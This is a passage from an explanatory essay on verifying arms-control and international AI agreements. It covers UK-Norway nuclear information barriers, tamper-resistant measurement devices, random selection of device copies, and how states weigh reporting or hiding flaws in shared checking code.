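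The teams began with cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for plutonium. According to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*, this let them discuss every technical problem freely. They tried the prototypes in June 2009 in an exercise in Norway, where the two countries reversed roles. Norway played a nuclear-armed state that was dismantling a bomb, and Britain sent the inspectors. Both devices worked. But the host supplied all the equipment for the secure area, and the inspectors skipped the hardest part of the problem, which is checking whether that equipment is genuine.

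By 2015 the device could measure plutonium. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) explains that it tests whether a sample's ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, two forms of the metal, is above an agreed threshold. A host may want to keep the exact ratio secret. If the threshold were 10 to 1, samples at 15 to 1 and 30 to 1 would both turn the light green, and the inspectors would learn only that each was above 10 to 1. The teams tested the device in autumn 2012 at Dounreay in Scotland, on samples of several hundred grams, with European inspectors present. They improved the analysis and tested the device again in 2014 on internationally recognised reference samples, which helped them estimate how often it would give a false green or a false red in a laboratory.

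They wrote the software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly language, to find out which version an inspector could check more easily. Ada is a high-level language that needs a compiler, while assembly language corresponds almost line for line to the machine's instructions. An inspector can match assembly code to the binary without trusting a compiler, but will find it harder to see what the program is meant to do. Both versions carried out the same mathematical analysis, so a mistake in it would have been in both.

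Norway and the United Kingdom recommend that treaty partners write a thorough joint specification covering the data, the analysis and every detail of the hardware and software. They call their own device a research tool and warn that using it in a real inspection would be difficult. In a 2010 exercise at a British weapons site, the host refused to describe the containers or hand over plans of the building. The Norwegian inspectors could not judge whether the host could fool the detector, and they never worked out a suitable inspection strategy.

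A green light also proves only that the container holds weapons-grade plutonium, so a plain lump of the metal would pass. Confirming that an item is what its owner claims is difficult, and experts call this the *initialization problem*. An enclave that reads whatever training logs its owner provides has the same problem.

### Why each side's inspection undoes the other's

An information barrier has to satisfy both the inspectors and the host. *Authentication* is how the inspectors become confident that the device is genuine and gives correct answers, and *certification* is how the host becomes confident that it leaks nothing. In their 2017 talk *Vintage Verification*, Kütt and Glaser, who worked on the problem at Princeton, call doing both at once a "fundamental unresolved challenge".

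If the inspectors bring a device they built themselves, they know it is correct, but the host has to make sure it contains no hidden memory or transmitter. The host takes it apart in private, finds nothing and puts it back together. The inspectors can then no longer be certain of the device, because the host could have replaced a chip. If they take it away to check it again, the host has to inspect it again too. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) describes the extreme case, in which a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the machine's light turn green whenever it likes.

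The problem gets worse after the measurement because the device has handled a secret. The British and Norwegian design would let inspectors examine every module after use except the one that processes the data. That module controls the colour of the light, so it is the one a cheating host would most want to alter. The two states could instead guard the device together from the moment both approve it, but Norway and the United Kingdom found that this takes a great deal of time and work.

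Software makes part of this easier, because each state can read its own copy of a checking program without damaging the other's. If both compile it and get the same hash, they have authenticated and certified the same file. The conflict remains for the machine that runs the program, so it matters a great deal for enclaves. A zero-knowledge proof avoids it because each state uses only its own computers, although the two still share the circuit.

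### Choosing at random between copies

Inspectors can limit tampering by having the host make several copies of the device. Suppose the host builds ten and alters one so that it always shows green. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement, so they use the altered copy with probability 1/10, or 1/n if there are n copies. Otherwise they use an unaltered copy, which shows red if the host presents a fake.

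The inspectors need to take some of the unused copies home and dismantle them. Otherwise the host could alter all ten. The host has little reason to object, because those copies have never measured a warhead. The table gives the odds if the inspectors open five of the nine unused copies and can recognise an altered one.

| Copies altered, out of 10 | Inspectors use an altered copy and find nothing | Inspectors find an altered copy |
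|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 78% |
| 3 | 5% | 92% |

The host's best option is to alter just one copy, and it still has an even chance of getting caught. The inspectors should make a new random draw for each warhead, because otherwise a host whose altered copy was chosen once could use it to pass any number of fakes.

The British and Norwegian teams planned something similar with modules. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module for a spare, then take the removed module away to examine it.

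Neither side should control the draw. Each could choose a digit, write it down with some random text and publish a hash of the note. Once both hashes are public, the two sides reveal their notes and add the digits, then use the copy whose number is the last digit of the sum. If one chose 7 and the other 8, the sum is 15, so they use copy number 5. A side that picks its digit at random knows that the result is random, whatever the other side does.

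A host could use the same method to protect itself against leaks from devices that the inspectors built. But it might not accept even a one-in-ten chance of revealing a warhead's design, since nobody can make a leaked design secret again. An inspecting state could more easily accept the same chance of a wrong answer about a single warhead.

Random selection doesn't protect against an error in the design. All ten copies contain the error, so the inspectors always use a faulty one, and the copies they dismantle match the agreed design. If the device ran the hypothetical checking program with the 32-bit counter, the total would overflow in every copy. All of AMD's EPYC Milan processors have the faulty start-up code, so a state that picked one at random from a thousand would still get a vulnerable chip.

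### A processor with 4,200 transistors

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) write that almost thirty years of research have not produced a widely accepted information barrier. Several groups built prototypes but had difficulty showing that the devices contained no hidden switches. Kütt and Glaser therefore built theirs around an Apple IIe, a home computer of the 1980s. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has about 4,200 transistors, whereas a modern AI chip has tens of billions.

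The 6502 has so few transistors that experts can examine every one and confirm that the chip is authentic. It is also old enough that its designers could not have known anyone would use it to inspect warheads, so they had no reason to plant a backdoor for that purpose. A state could still manufacture a counterfeit 6502 today, but would have few places to hide anything in it.

The prototype connects the Apple to an ordinary radiation detector through an open-source circuit board and compares radiation signatures with a chi-squared test. In its usual form, the test takes the difference between the measured and expected counts in each energy range, squares it, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. If the expected count is 100 and the measured count is 120, that range contributes 20²/100 = 4, whereas chance alone would contribute about 1 on average. The prototype could detect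 subtle differences between signatures in two to three minutes.

An old processor could also add up a list of declared training runs, but it could not repeat any of the training to check the list, and it would not protect against a bug in the program. The 6502 handles eight bits at a time, so a programmer has to link bytes together to count beyond 255, and linking four would produce the same 32-bit counter that overflows.

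In *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser would prefer information barriers to use a common toolkit that many people had tested intensively. Earlier barriers mostly used their own hardware and software. A common toolkit would get more scrutiny than a single prototype, but any flaw that testers missed would be in every device built with it.

### What the AI proposals settle about the code

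Proposals for verifying AI agreements go into much more detail on hardware than on who would write and maintain the checking code. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, covers technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, does not focus on institutions either, but it recommends that all parties use the same device designs, which should be simple, open-source, vetted by both sides and perhaps developed jointly. The inspected state would oversee the devices' manufacture, scan them and dismantle a random sample.

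For the software, the RAND researchers suggest formally proving small components correct, hiring experts to attack it, and patching any flaws found. They also compare fixed tests written in advance, human auditors and AI auditors. Fixed tests require a great deal of foresight. Human auditors can follow up on surprises, but they learn secrets as they work. An AI auditor could also follow up, and the states could then wipe its memory, but in 2025 the researchers found it unclear when AI agents would be reliable enough. They lean towards publishing some checks and keeping others secret, so that a cheater would have to worry about checks it had never seen.

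In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose that engineers from rival states write the code together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification, or that developers work in public. They favour bounties for finding flaws, because even the United States and China might miss something. Only the first person to register a flaw would be paid, and the sums could rise with each version of the software. They also raise the idea of installing separately designed systems from the inspecting state, the inspected state and a third party. These systems would alert everyone if their results differed.

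Harack and colleagues illustrate the benefit of parallel checks with two mechanisms, one that a cheat has a 20 percent chance of getting past and another that the cheat has a 5 percent chance of getting past. If the two are independent, the cheat has a 1 percent chance of getting past both. A fault shared by both, such as a wrong specification, would undo much of that benefit.

Some designs, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees by their developers, would put the agreed rules on a secure processor next to each AI chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes agreements in which the devices only verify compliance from agreements in which they enforce international rules. A bug in an enforcing device could block lawful work as well as allow unlawful work. Whoever could update the device's code could also change the rules without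 renegotiating the treaty, so who signs the updates would matter as much as the treaty's text.

### Two halves that each side trusts separately

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that taps every cable carrying information between a data centre and the outside world. The design does not require a processor that both states trust. The paper cites a survey which concluded that no single technique can give enough assurance about a chip against a highly capable adversary, and that a chip with tampered hardware cannot be patched after installation.

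The inspecting state's part of the device hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes home. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without any electronics, gives the inspected state a copy of the transmission. The inspected state has the same traffic, so it can calculate the hashes itself and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Later the inspecting state picks some hashes at random, and the inspected state must send the matching data to a secure facility that checks the data without showing it to the inspectors. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random picks have a 96 percent chance of including at least one false record.

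This arrangement avoids much of the conflict between authentication and certification. The inspecting state trusts the hashes because its own equipment makes them, and the inspected state trusts the equipment because it sees all of the equipment's output. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap materials.

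Their design only records the evidence. Other code must rerun the recorded work and check whether it complied with the agreement. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay explaining the design for a general audience, describes an audit room in which each state has its own computer and suggests that a neutral party's computer could settle disagreements.

None of these systems is ready for a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes the mechanisms a treaty most needs, such as an on-chip meter for computing power, as still at the research stage. IFP, an American think tank, has urged the US government to use its talks with China on AI to prepare verification measures. Those talks would be a good place to agree on who maintains the code, before either state has built a device it wants to defend.

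### When keeping quiet pays

If a bug made the inspecting state's part of Cankaya's device skip the last few bytes of some messages, the inspected state would notice at once because its own hashes would be different. An honest state would complain, since the mismatch might later look like cheating. A dishonest one could skip the same bytes when computing its own hashes and use them to smuggle data out. In a later audit, it could replace the smuggled data with anything harmless, and the hashes would still match.

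A simple calculation shows when a state gains by keeping quiet. Suppose that both states use the same flawed program to check each other. Let V be what a state would gain by exploiting the flaw, L what it would lose if its rival exploited it, and q the chance that the rival also finds it and uses it. Reporting the flaw removes both the gain and the danger, so it is worth 0. Keeping quiet is worth

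V − q·L

If V and L are equal, keeping quiet is better unless the rival is certain to find the flaw too. If the state fears its rival's cheating three times as much as it values its own, it should report when q is above a third. A state that never intends to cheat has V = 0 and should always report, although its intelligence service might argue for keeping the flaw in reserve in case the agreement collapsed.

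If each state writes its own program to check the other, the incentive to report flaws is weaker. A flaw in the program that checks state A does not threaten A, so L is 0 and A has no selfish reason to report it. This is an argument for checking both states with the same program, even though both would then be exposed to its bugs.

A zero-knowledge verifier is an exception, because it never handles the secret records. The inspecting state can write its own verifier, keep it private and repair it at any time, as long as the verifier hashes the same values as the prover. The inspecting state has a strong incentive to find bugs, because it is the one harmed if its verifier accepts a false proof. The inspected state can't search the code for bugs if it has never seen it.

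A state can't have the same privacy for code that reads its rival's records. Harack and colleagues give the example of code that secretly tests whether a rival's AI model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, which would reveal a weakness in the rival's military. The inspected state will therefore insist on reading the code first, and may find a flaw in it.

Building a device jointly makes it harder to plant a flaw, because engineers from the other side read every line. It protects less well against an engineer who later notices an accidental flaw and tells only their own government. The British and Norwegian project did not test whether participants would be honest, because the two countries are allies and neither had anything to gain by deceiving the other about a prototype.

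A neutral body would report the flaws it found because it has no wish to cheat. The RAND researchers expect inspected states to trust it more readily than they would trust a rival, but note that it might take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence capabilities. It would also find only some of the flaws, and would not hear about those that a state's own experts had found and hidden. It would be more useful for receiving reports, passing them to both sides at the same time and publishing the repairs.

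Publishing the code helps by shortening the life of a hidden flaw. Suppose outside researchers have a 20 percent chance each year of finding it. The chance that they find it within five years is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

If the treaty requires both states to keep their records and rerun old checks after every repair, a state that used the flaw in the first year has a two-in-three chance of being exposed by the end of the fifth year. It then has to consider both its rival and every researcher who might read the code during that time.

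Bounties also make it riskier for a government to hide a flaw, because an employee who knew about it might report it for the money. Whistleblower programmes, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes among its layers of verification, could also offer that employee protection. These programmes work best when many people have to keep the secret, though, and a handful of people can hide a software flaw.

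AI auditors change q. Two states that used the same model would probably find the same flaws, so reporting would become the safer choice. If one state had a much stronger model than its rival, it could expect the flaws it found to stay private, and q would fall. The neutral body could reduce this advantage by running the best models available to it on every new version and automatically sending the results to both states.

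A state that is exploiting a flaw has a reason to delay its repair, and if every change needs both states' consent, it can keep asking for more time to review. The agreement could instead let either state add a check to the shared program at once, but require both to agree before removing one. An added check that can only reject records can't turn a failing verdict into a pass. It could still reject honest records, so the two states would also need to agree on a set of sample records that every new version must accept.
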